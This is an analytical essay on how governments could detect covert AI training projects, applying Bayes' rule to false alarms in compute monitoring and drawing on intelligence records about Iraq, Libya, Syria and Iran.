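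China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless and a smear on the achievements of the country's AI industry. After the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published in June.

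The ministry's second argument is about purpose, and Anthropic could not answer it with better logs. Anthropic has good evidence that someone was collecting training data and that this broke its terms of service. But those terms are one company's conditions of sale, and no agreement between the two countries defines which kinds of distillation are forbidden.

The evidence was weakest on what the Chinese companies had gained. Anthropic argued that their apparently rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthened the case for export controls, which it has long supported. Anthropic can use its logs to count the answers it sent, but not to measure how much they improved another company's model. Kratsios himself said that the copies did not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six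 Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted in October that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

In July, American officials described Moonshot's Kimi K3 model as a product of theft. Researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence of this, and some credited the company's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A second company's accusation makes it more likely that Moonshot was copying, but doesn't show how good its model would have been without copying.

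## Why a search without an incident produces false alarms

OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot made it more likely that the company had been copying, but it is hard to say how much more. That depends on how often such evidence turns up against innocent companies, and on how likely Moonshot was to be guilty before anyone looked. Bayes' rule, a formula that bears the name of the Reverend Thomas Bayes, combines the two. *Theorem for Prediction*, a 1967 article on the CIA's website, gives it in a form simple enough for mental arithmetic:

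R = P × L

P is the prior odds, or the odds in favour of a suspicion before the new evidence. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. R is the revised odds. Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance for and three against, a probability of 25 per cent.

### The same evidence in two investigations

If investigators find a certain kind of evidence 90 per cent of the time when a suspicion is true and 5 per cent when it is false, L is 18. These rates and the numbers of suspects below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for secret AI projects.

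Suppose that after a cyberattack, investigators have four equally likely suspects and know that exactly one did it. The prior odds that state A did it are 1 to 3. If they find the evidence against A, it multiplies those odds by 18, to 18 to 3, and the probability that A did it rises from 25 per cent to about 86 per cent.

Suppose a government is watching 200 laboratories and data centres, two of which are running prohibited projects. The prior odds that any one site is running such a project are 2 to 198. The same evidence raises those odds to 36 to 198, so a flagged site has only about a 15 per cent chance of running a prohibited project.

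False alarms are common because there are so many innocent candidates. Investigators can expect to flag 1.8 of the two guilty candidates and 9.9 of the 198 innocent ones, or nearly twelve in total. If nobody were guilty, they would still flag about ten. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about three, so the government couldn't tell from the length of the list whether any candidate was guilty.

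Evidence that turns up against 90 per cent of guilty candidates does not make a flagged candidate 90 per cent likely to be guilty, but people can easily confuse the two probabilities. Intelligence agencies know that their staff make similar mistakes. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles from 1978 to 1986 for the agency's analysts, has a chapter on biases in estimating probabilities.

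Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged candidate is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Investigators find the evidence against every guilty candidate, instead of 90% | 17% |
| They find it against 1% of innocent candidates, instead of 5% | 48% |
| 20 of the 200 candidates are guilty, instead of two | 67% |
| There are 2,000 candidates, of which two are guilty | 2% |

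The share of flagged projects that are false alarms depends mainly on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are dangerous, and on how often investigators flag harmless ones. Detecting more of the dangerous projects barely lowers the share of false alarms, because there are so few dangerous projects.

Real lists may be much longer than 200. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. If investigators wrongly flagged 5 per cent of these sites, they would have 17 to 66 false alarms among those above 10 megawatts and 500 to 1,500 among those above 0.1 megawatts.

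The rate of false alarms is also hard to establish in advance. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, proposes finding undeclared AI chips through electricity records. AI clusters run around the clock, whereas most businesses close at night, so a building with a large and almost constant load would stand out. To estimate how many ordinary buildings fit this description, Parshall checked two datasets of buildings that draw at least 50 kilowatts on average. In real meter readings, 6 of 796 buildings had a nearly constant load. In a model of the whole American building stock, about 7.5 of 492,000 did. The meter readings aren't from a representative sample, but if their rate held nationally, inspectors would have around 3,700 innocent buildings to visit, compared with about eight if the model is right.

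### When a second source helps

Suppose investigators in the search of 200 find a second piece of evidence against a flagged candidate, as reliable as the first. If the two are independent, the odds of guilt are multiplied by 18 again, raising the probability from 15 per cent to about 77. On average, investigators would flag 1.6 guilty candidates and 0.5 innocent ones twice.

Two sources are independent if, among innocent candidates, those flagged by one source are no more likely than the rest to be flagged by the other, and the same holds among guilty candidates. Two newspapers that quote the same official are not independent, nor are two intelligence agencies that have talked to the same defector. A source that merely repeats another has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 15 per cent however many times investigators hear the story. Investigators can easily mistake repetition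 for confirmation when agencies hide their sources from one another, and this mistake helped to mislead US intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

Independent sources can also make the same mistake. A cryptocurrency mine, like an AI data centre, needs rows of cooling equipment and a large, steady supply of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. An analyst with satellite images and another with electricity records could both mistake the same mine for an AI data centre, and each would seem to confirm the other's finding.

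Suppose the second source flags 95 per cent of the guilty candidates that the first had flagged, and half of the innocent ones. A second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 and raises the probability of guilt from 15 per cent to about 26 per cent, well below 77 per cent.

Investigators do better with sources whose errors are unrelated. An employee might invent a violation out of boredom or spite, but unusual cooling in the building doesn't make that more likely. Baker and colleagues call their six approaches to verification "largely independent" and combine sensors with people mainly for this reason. Some of the six are less independent than that suggests. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews both need employees who are willing to talk, so a loyal workforce could defeat both.

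### What an empty search proves

A government that searches and finds nothing also has to lower its estimate of the chance that a project exists. For example, a government might start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project. If its search would detect a real project 90 per cent of the time and report a non-existent one 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to under 3 per cent. If the search would detect only 30 per cent of real projects, with the same rate of false alarms, the probability falls only to about 16 per cent, and the government has learned very little.

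Before the government takes reassurance from a search that finds nothing, it needs to know what the search would have caught. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is good evidence that satellites can find large data centres whose owners aren't hiding them. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners actively concealed their sites, investigators could not rule out hidden ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

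Searching again is useful if the new search could find what the old one missed. If three independent searches, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding a project, all found nothing, the chance that a project exists would fall from 20 per cent to about 9. Three photographs of the same roof would not lower it that far, because all three would miss chips kept in the basement.

### Beijing Military City

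In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. US intelligence believes it will be a wartime command centre, according to AsiaNews (2025). It covers about 1,500 acres and will be at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Asia Times reported that satellite images showed at least 100 cranes, that guards had turned the newspaper's reporters away, and that military experts expected fortified bunkers. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, thought the site looked more like an administrative organisation or a large training base than a nuclear bunker.

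Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a further use for the complex in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that the complex could conceal a huge data centre because its heavy security would not seem unusual, there are signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

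Webster acknowledged that his review, which he called preliminary and non-specialist, found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site. He added that if the Chinese Communist Party were committed to a covert programme, it would of course try to conceal the evidence.

Finding no evidence of a data centre doesn't support the suspicion that one is hidden at the site. If the concealment were perfect, investigators would find nothing whether or not there was a data centre, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't change. If the concealment were less than perfect, finding nothing should make them a little less suspicious. It could make them more suspicious only if they would have expected to find something at an innocent site. For example, if forty AI researchers who normally publish every few months all stopped at once, their silence would need explaining.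 The absence of visible AI chips at a command centre needs no explanation, because an innocent command centre wouldn't be expected to have any. Investigators who treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment can also never clear the site, because they will interpret every further empty search the same way.

The other features Webster lists are weak evidence because a command centre would have most of them anyway. Suppose 95 per cent of complexes with a hidden AI project have this kind of security, space and construction, and so do 90 per cent of complexes without one. Someone who began by thinking there was a 1 per cent chance of a hidden AI project would still put it at about 1 per cent after considering these features.

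Webster only claims that the site could have this purpose, and an intelligence agency might reasonably add it to a list of places to check, but the list would be long. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the sea floor, disused mines and ordinary industrial buildings, and concludes that industrial buildings are the easiest option. A government has to divide whatever probability it gives to a hidden Chinese project among all these places. Webster favours one giant campus because training slows down when chips are far apart, but Parshall's calculations suggest that splitting a run over a few well-connected sites would take little extra computation.

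### What spoils the calculation

The base rate, or how common secret projects are, is the hardest number to find. Two officials who assume different base rates could agree about every piece of evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. Analysts can reduce this confusion by reporting the strength of the evidence separately from their estimate of the base rate.

Analysts of other kinds of threat can test their methods on past cases. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, a 1972 article on the CIA's website, recommends the theorem for strategic warning, which means spotting an imminent attack such as the one on Pearl Harbor. It proposes testing the method on old international crises, using only the evidence available before anyone knew how they would end. Crises that ended peacefully are as useful for this as wars, because they show how often the same signs appear when no attack is coming. Even with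 real crises to work on, CIA analysts recognised "many limitations" in the method in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, and found their results on the Middle East less satisfying than those from their two other projects. Secret AI projects have no such history to test against. The AI Futures Project, which estimated how many chips China could divert, says in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that it remains substantially uncertain.

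The base rate also depends on how well governments are watching. Parshall quotes a result from the theory of inspections, according to which a rational cheat goes ahead only if

probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from a secret project is worth nine times the penalty, the chance of being caught must reach 90 per cent before the project stops being worthwhile. Better monitoring should deter some cheats, but a larger share of the remaining alarms will then be false. If one of the two guilty candidates in the search of 200 gives up, the chance that a flagged candidate is guilty drops from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent.

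Those who carry on will change their behaviour in response to what the inspectors watch. Baker and colleagues expect a cheat to choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime is only about as good as its weakest part. They add that a cheat might break the rules a little in several places at once. MIRI's draft agreement lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them, and anyone planning a secret project can read that limit. Parshall points out that an evader could connect such a cluster to the electricity supply of a much larger business, where its steady load would not stand out.

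Suppose adaptation of this sort cuts the chance of finding evidence against a guilty candidate from 90 per cent to 10, while innocent candidates, who have no reason to hide, still set off false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 2, and a flagged candidate in the search of 200 is now only 2 per cent likely to be guilty. Finding nothing also becomes almost no evidence of innocence, since it would lower the probability of guilt only from 20 per cent to 19.

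Parshall estimates that someone who adapted by using 16-chip clusters would need about 130 of them, each with its own host business, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations within two years. The chips would be harder to find, but the owners, electricians and repair technicians would all be potential whistleblowers.

Analysts can also spoil the calculation by looking hardest where they already suspect something. If they check an innocent site for ten independent suspicious signs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 5 per cent if they check for only one sign. An analyst who treats an alarm from ten checks as if it came from a single check will greatly overrate it. The analyst may then examine the site still more closely because of the alarm, which will probably produce another.

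*Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) identifies a similar danger in cyber investigations that rely on motive. So many actors have a motive for any given attack that investigators can easily accuse the wrong one, and Canfil warned that such errors lead to "circular reasoning and self-reinforcing animosity between governments". A government searching for dangerous AI projects would suspect whichever rival it already feared. If it searched only that country, every project it found would be there, and the results would seem to justify its choice of where to look.

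Random inspections avoid both problems, because a cheat can't predict them and an analyst can't steer them. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could each hide a 16-chip cluster behind a larger load. If 130 of them did, inspectors would need to make about 5,300 random visits over two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Only about three of those visits would find a cluster, but nobody would have accused the owners of the other sites, who would be under no more suspicion than a restaurant is during a routine hygiene check. The figures assume that inspectors always recognise a cluster. A smaller training run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of catching it.

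### Shortening the list

A defender of AI verification can reply that investigators could raise the base rate above one in a hundred by first ruling out unlikely suspects. Canfil advises investigators of cyberattacks to work out which states had the means, the opportunity and an incentive to use private hackers, and to drop the rest, before looking at the technical details. For AI, the obvious way to narrow the list is a register of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

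Suppose a register and regular inspections show that 180 of the 200 candidates are using their chips as declared, and both guilty ones are among the remaining 20. A candidate flagged on the same evidence is now 67 per cent likely to be guilty, up from 15 per cent, and investigators can expect about one false alarm instead of ten.

This works only if the register is accurate. If one of the guilty owners had fooled the inspectors, a flagged candidate among the remaining 20 would be 49 per cent likely to be guilty, and nobody would be investigating that owner's project. Investigators must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If a site is on the short list because its chips are missing, the missing chips aren't new evidence against it.

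A complete chip register would also give investigators a definite event to start from, as missing electricity did for the power company BC Hydro. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak. Each used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro knew that hidden sites existed because the electricity was missing. It compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount that customers' meters recorded, used about 9,000 devices to narrow down where the difference was going, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. An AI developer who pays the electricity bill leaves no such gap. But if the register showed that 10,000 chips were missing, investigators would know that the chips had to be somewhere, even if they did not know why they were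 missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from its first day, inspectors would have to search only for chips that owners had hidden before tracking began. But as algorithms and hardware improve, a dangerous project will probably need fewer chips, and more places will be able to hold them. In the United States alone, millions of commercial customers use electricity in the range where a cluster of 100 H100s would blend in.

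## What the record on hidden weapons programmes shows

Governments can test their judgement against past secret weapons programmes, since they have no past secret AI projects to use. Intelligence agencies have assessed such weapons programmes for decades, often before anyone had finished a weapon. In several cases, inspectors, defectors or an invading army later revealed what had been there, and official inquiries compared it with what the agencies had believed.

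Two inquiries supply most of the detail on Iraq. In Britain, a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler published the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review. In the United States, the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

### Iraq before 1991

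To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium in a form that can explode. It has to enrich natural uranium first, for example by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. In September 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes agreed assessments for ministers, estimated that without significant foreign help Iraq was at least three years from producing fissile material and four from having enough for one weapon. In November, US agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme to build one.

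The JIC also considered whether Iraq could get a weapon sooner by diverting the nuclear material for its civil reactors, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected. Iraq might conceivably make a single untested weapon this way by the end of 1990, and there were some signs that Saddam Hussein had authorised such a project. But the JIC thought the technical difficulties "virtually insurmountable" in so short a time, and an IAEA inspection in November gave no reason to think that Iraq had diverted anything.

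In early 1991 a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and bombed nearly all of its key nuclear facilities. Inspectors who arrived after the war found a much larger programme than any intelligence agency had suspected. British analysts had assumed that Iraq would use centrifuges, but Iraq had investigated four ways of enriching uranium and had got furthest with electromagnetic separation. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee now thought that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993 if the war had not interrupted the work. Its earlier estimate had implied late 1994 at the earliest, and the American estimate was several years later than that.

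Analysts can easily miss a project that takes a route they aren't watching. The Committee of Privy Counsellors recalls a British rocket expert in the Second World War who insisted that an object on German test stands could not be a rocket. He knew only about solid-fuel rockets, and the object was a V-2, which burned liquid fuel. An agency that expects a dangerous AI system to come from one enormous training run could make a similar mistake.

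The IAEA's inspection in November 1990 was accurate, but it covered only the material that Iraq had declared, and most of the weapons work was elsewhere. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that inspections designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But in every known case, outsiders discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon.

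Even limited inspections may have helped. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq admitted that in August 1990 it had begun the same short cut that the JIC had considered. Iraq said it gave up because the IAEA would have noticed. The JIC thought that Iraq had too little fissile material for the plan to work. British analysts had anticipated the plan, seen hints of it and correctly judged that it would fail, but they missed most of the wider programme.

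The agencies also overestimated some of Iraq's weapons, as a comparison with Iraq's later declarations shows. Inspectors could not verify all the declared figures.

| | Estimate before the 1991 war | What Iraq later declared it had produced |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | Up to 1,000 litres (US) | 30,165 litres |
| Chemical agents | 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes in stock, soon revised to 6,000 to 10,000 (UK) | 3,859 tonnes, much of it already used |
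| Al Hussein missiles | About 250 (UK) | 387 |
| Al Abbas missiles | Up to 150 (UK) | 17 |

The British estimate for the two missile types together was almost exactly right, but the split between them was badly wrong.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

When inspectors left Iraq in 1998, intelligence agencies lost what had often been their best source. In March 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and it later obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to that use and more likely to be casings for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department.

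In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded with moderate confidence in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department agreed with the conclusion but rejected the main evidence for it, relying instead on other signs, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and a report that it was seeking uranium from Niger. The WMD Commission later found that these signs did not make a persuasive case.

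The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for the rockets.

Analysts could have worked out before the war that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. The tubes matched the size and alloy of those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's rocket specialists called use in rockets "highly unlikely", but they did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, which the Energy Department had published within the government in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

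The number of tubes Iraq sought was also odd for a nuclear programme. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to produce enough uranium for one weapon a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country with a secret nuclear programme had ever run that many centrifuges.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. They considered how well the tubes suited centrifuges but gave too little thought to how well they suited rockets, which Iraq said they were for. They also treated Iraq's explanation as a cover story, and after that almost nothing Iraq said could count in its favour. The WMD Commission writes that analysts had in effect "shifted the burden of proof" and demanded evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

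The innocent explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, left it unclear why Iraq had asked for unusually precise tubes when it was also accepting cruder ones made at home. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and fear. The head of Iraq's military industry made unreasonable demands, and his engineers tightened the specifications partly to look as if they were solving the rockets' accuracy problems. Foreign analysts would have struggled to guess this, and an AI company's odd purchases could have equally mundane causes.

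The agencies were more confident about biological weapons and just as wrong. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had them, mainly because an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball claimed that Iraq was making them in mobile factories. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him, which came through a foreign intelligence service that would not let Americans question him. The defence officials who passed on the reports did not try to find out whether he was truthful, because they thought that was the analysts' job.

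In December 2000, analysts using Curveball's reports wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, CIA analysts relying on his reports judged that production was continuing. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of the three a fabricator but had failed to withdraw his report, which went into the estimate. Another recanted after the war. US Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on all these sources when he addressed the United Nations in February 2003, and nobody had told him of the serious doubts about Curveball.

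The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Two trailers that the CIA had identified as probable mobile weapons plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen. ODNI's 2018 definition of high confidence requires that investigators see no viable alternative. The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons plants would probably not meet that standard, because it came mainly from one man whom the CIA could not question.

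The American and British inquiries treated the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa differently. An Iraqi official visited Niger in 1999, and uranium makes up almost three-quarters of that country's exports. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that Britain had intelligence from several sources that the visit was about buying uranium, and concluded that the government's statements were "well-founded". According to the WMD Commission, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Iraq said the official had come to invite Niger's president to visit. Documents describing a sale were forged, although Britain had not relied on them.

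Both inquiries could be right, because a government can have good grounds for a suspicion that turns out to be false. Anyone who reviews an accusation about an AI project would have to judge separately whether it was true and whether the government had good grounds for it at the time.

The WMD Commission found no sign that political pressure had altered the American judgements. In Britain, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Prime Minister Tony Blair told parliament that "No one lied" about the intelligence. However, a US Energy Department analyst admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, though the analyst insisted that nobody had pressed the department to agree. Agencies can evidently be reluctant to contradict a government preparing for war even if nobody orders them to keep quiet.

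### Libya

British and American intelligence did much better on Libya in the same years. During the 1990s they picked up occasional clues that A.Q. Khan, who had directed Pakistan's nuclear programme, was discussing sales of nuclear technology. In April 2000 the JIC reported that someone was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, and that there was evidence linking this to Khan. By July 2002 it had concluded that his network was central to Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

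The agencies eventually knew about a factory in Malaysia, associates in Dubai, and the banks and shipping companies the network used. They let the network run for a while to learn about its other customers. In October 2003 they had a ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where investigators found centrifuge parts on board. Two months later Libya publicly gave up its weapons programmes. International inspectors and British and American experts checked what Libya declared and confirmed most of the JIC's assessments.

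The Committee of Privy Counsellors credits the success of the Libyan operation to a team of experts who worked on the case for years and to British agencies that shared even their most sensitive information at working level. The team had several kinds of evidence and followed the equipment through the whole supply chain, whereas the case against Iraq depended heavily on one component and one engineer's account. Proposals to track AI chips from the factory onwards resemble the Libyan operation more than the case against Iraq.

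Even in this case, the committee could not establish exactly why Muammar Gaddafi gave up his programmes. It thought the invasion of Iraq had probably sped up a change already under way, but called the invasion's influence a matter of judgement.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

In 2007 US agencies had different levels of confidence about a Syrian facility and about its purpose, and they later explained the difference publicly. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how the case developed. From 2001 the agencies had information that North Korean nuclear organisations were working with senior Syrian officials. In 2005 they heard of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates.

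Syria had disguised the building's shape with thin walls and a false roof, and from outside analysts could see no large electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system. In spring 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in these photographs to those in satellite images. The interior photographs showed a reactor vessel much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. No power lines left the site, and the reactor was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had.

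At the time of the Israeli strike, the agencies held four conclusions, with different degrees of confidence:

- The building was a nuclear reactor: high confidence.
- Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade: high confidence.
- North Koreans were helping to build this reactor: medium confidence, which rose after the strike.
- The reactor was meant to supply a nuclear weapons programme: low confidence.

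The officials said they believed the last conclusion because they could think of no other use for the plutonium. They gave it a low grade because they had not found the rest of a weapons programme. To use the plutonium in a bomb, Syria would need a plant to separate it from the spent fuel, and the agencies knew of none in the area. The officials had nothing they could share when asked where the uranium fuel would come from. One official explained that the grades showed how much evidence supported each conclusion, not how strongly the agencies believed it.

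Policymakers can easily miss this distinction. On the day of the briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not intended for peaceful purposes. This matched what the officials believed but did not indicate that the evidence was limited.

The United States considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled. Israel saw a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The officials said that Israel had neither asked for nor received American approval. They attributed the two countries' different responses to Israel's view of the danger, and did not say that low confidence in a weapons programme had held the United States back. But the gap in the evidence mattered less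 to Israel, which regarded the reactor itself as intolerable, than it would have to a government that needed proof of a bomb.

The agencies were more certain about how soon the reactor could start. After Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007, there was no remaining work that satellites could detect before startup. Syria could have started the reactor at any time, although the analysts thought weeks or months of testing were likely first.

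Syria tried to get rid of the reactor's ruins by blowing them up in October, but this exposed reinforced-concrete structures that matched the analysts' computer model of the inside. Syria continued to deny that the building was a reactor, and President Bashar al-Assad called it "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. In April 2008 the agencies still had low confidence that the reactor was meant for weapons. Because it had been destroyed, they could not wait to see what Syria would have done with the plutonium.

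### Iran

At the same briefing, an official complained that journalists had misunderstood a recent American estimate on Iran, and blamed the estimate's "unfortunate choice of words". The three main parts of a nuclear weapons programme are producing fissile material, building missiles or another means of delivery, and designing the weapon. As far as the agencies knew, Iran had halted only the design work, which had been secret. It was still enriching uranium and developing missiles.

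Iran said it was enriching uranium to just under 4 per cent, the level for power stations. Weapons need about 90 per cent, and a state can get there by keeping the uranium in the centrifuges for longer. It can therefore come much closer to a weapon without deciding to build one. Allison and Herzog (2025) call this strategy "hedging" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. A state that hedges builds up advanced technology under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision about weapons. Spies looking for that decision may find nothing because nobody has made it yet.

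Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. Destroying a plant can reduce what a state is able to make, but it doesn't show whether the state's leaders intended to make a weapon.

### Why purpose is harder to judge than equipment

Intelligence agencies judged hidden weapons programmes most accurately when they could look inside a facility or trace its parts from the supplier. They were less accurate when they had to infer a government's intentions, and they made serious errors when they inferred those intentions from an object with an ordinary use. They could also fail to find a facility at all, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

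The Committee of Privy Counsellors distinguishes secrets from mysteries. A secret is something a spy could in principle find out, such as where an enemy's troops are or how the enemy plans to use them. A mystery is essentially unknowable, such as how a leader would react to events that have not happened yet. Analysts have to judge both, but better spying helps mainly with secrets.

Whether a laboratory has 50,000 undeclared chips is a secret, and so is a minister's order to build a system that could disable a rival's defences. What the minister would do with the system is closer to a mystery. The Syrian engineers knew that their reactor would produce plutonium, but AI developers may not know in advance what a model will be able to do.

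Famous cases like these cannot show how often agencies are right. Inquiries tend to investigate spectacular failures, and governments like to publicise successes. A programme that nobody discovered would not appear in the record.

### How one mistake led to another

The discovery in 1991 of a hidden programme that American analysts had missed helps to explain their mistake in 2002. They worried that they might be facing another, and they discounted innocent explanations so as not to be fooled again. The British inquiry calls this a well-known phenomenon, in which "memory of past failures can cause over-estimation next time around".

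Some of the overestimates began as worst-case figures. Just before the 1991 war, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) estimated that Iraq's chemical weapons plants could produce 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year. It assumed that they had run at full capacity for the two years since the war with Iran, which gave an estimated stock of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. This was a reasonable worst case to give commanders whose troops might face the weapons. After May 1991, however, the JIC kept using figures calculated this way without labelling them as worst cases.

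The Committee of Privy Counsellors saw a risk that officials would compare Iraq's declarations with these figures and conclude that Iraq was hiding the difference. Iraq eventually declared that it had produced 3,859 tonnes and used roughly 2,650 of them in the war with Iran. If that was true, Iraq had at most about 1,200 tonnes left in 1991, and an honest declaration would have looked thousands of tonnes short.

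An agency could easily make the same mistake with AI chips. If it estimates a country's computing capacity from sales records and assumes that every chip still works and runs all day, the country will seem to be hiding chips when it truthfully declares that many have failed or are idle. The agency could avoid this by publishing a central estimate alongside the worst case and stating the assumptions with both.

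Iraq's conduct also justified much of the suspicion. The government hid parts of its weapons programmes from inspectors for years, and admitted the full scale of its biological programme only after Hussein Kamil defected. Kamil also said that Iraq had no chemical weapons left, and the JIC at first thought it unlikely that Iraq had hidden a significant stock. But the admissions showed how much Iraq had concealed, and by 1996 the JIC again doubted Iraq's accounts. The WMD Commission considers it reasonable that analysts started from the hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding weapons, but they went wrong when they stopped treating it as something to test.

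A government that had lied about an AI project would face the same difficulty. Its rivals would have good reason to distrust its next denial, and it might be unable to prove that it had stopped.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because it is unusually easy to monitor. Baker notes that obtaining it is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation. Allison and Herzog add that producing fissile material usually causes detectable emissions or needs large, visible plants, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory.

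Analysts can also estimate how many weapons a given amount of fissile material could make. US analysts calculated that centrifuges made from all the tubes Iraq wanted could produce 170 to 260 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for eight to ten weapons, or very roughly 20 to 25 kilograms for each. No comparable figure exists for AI, because the number of chips that a dangerous system needs depends on its algorithms.

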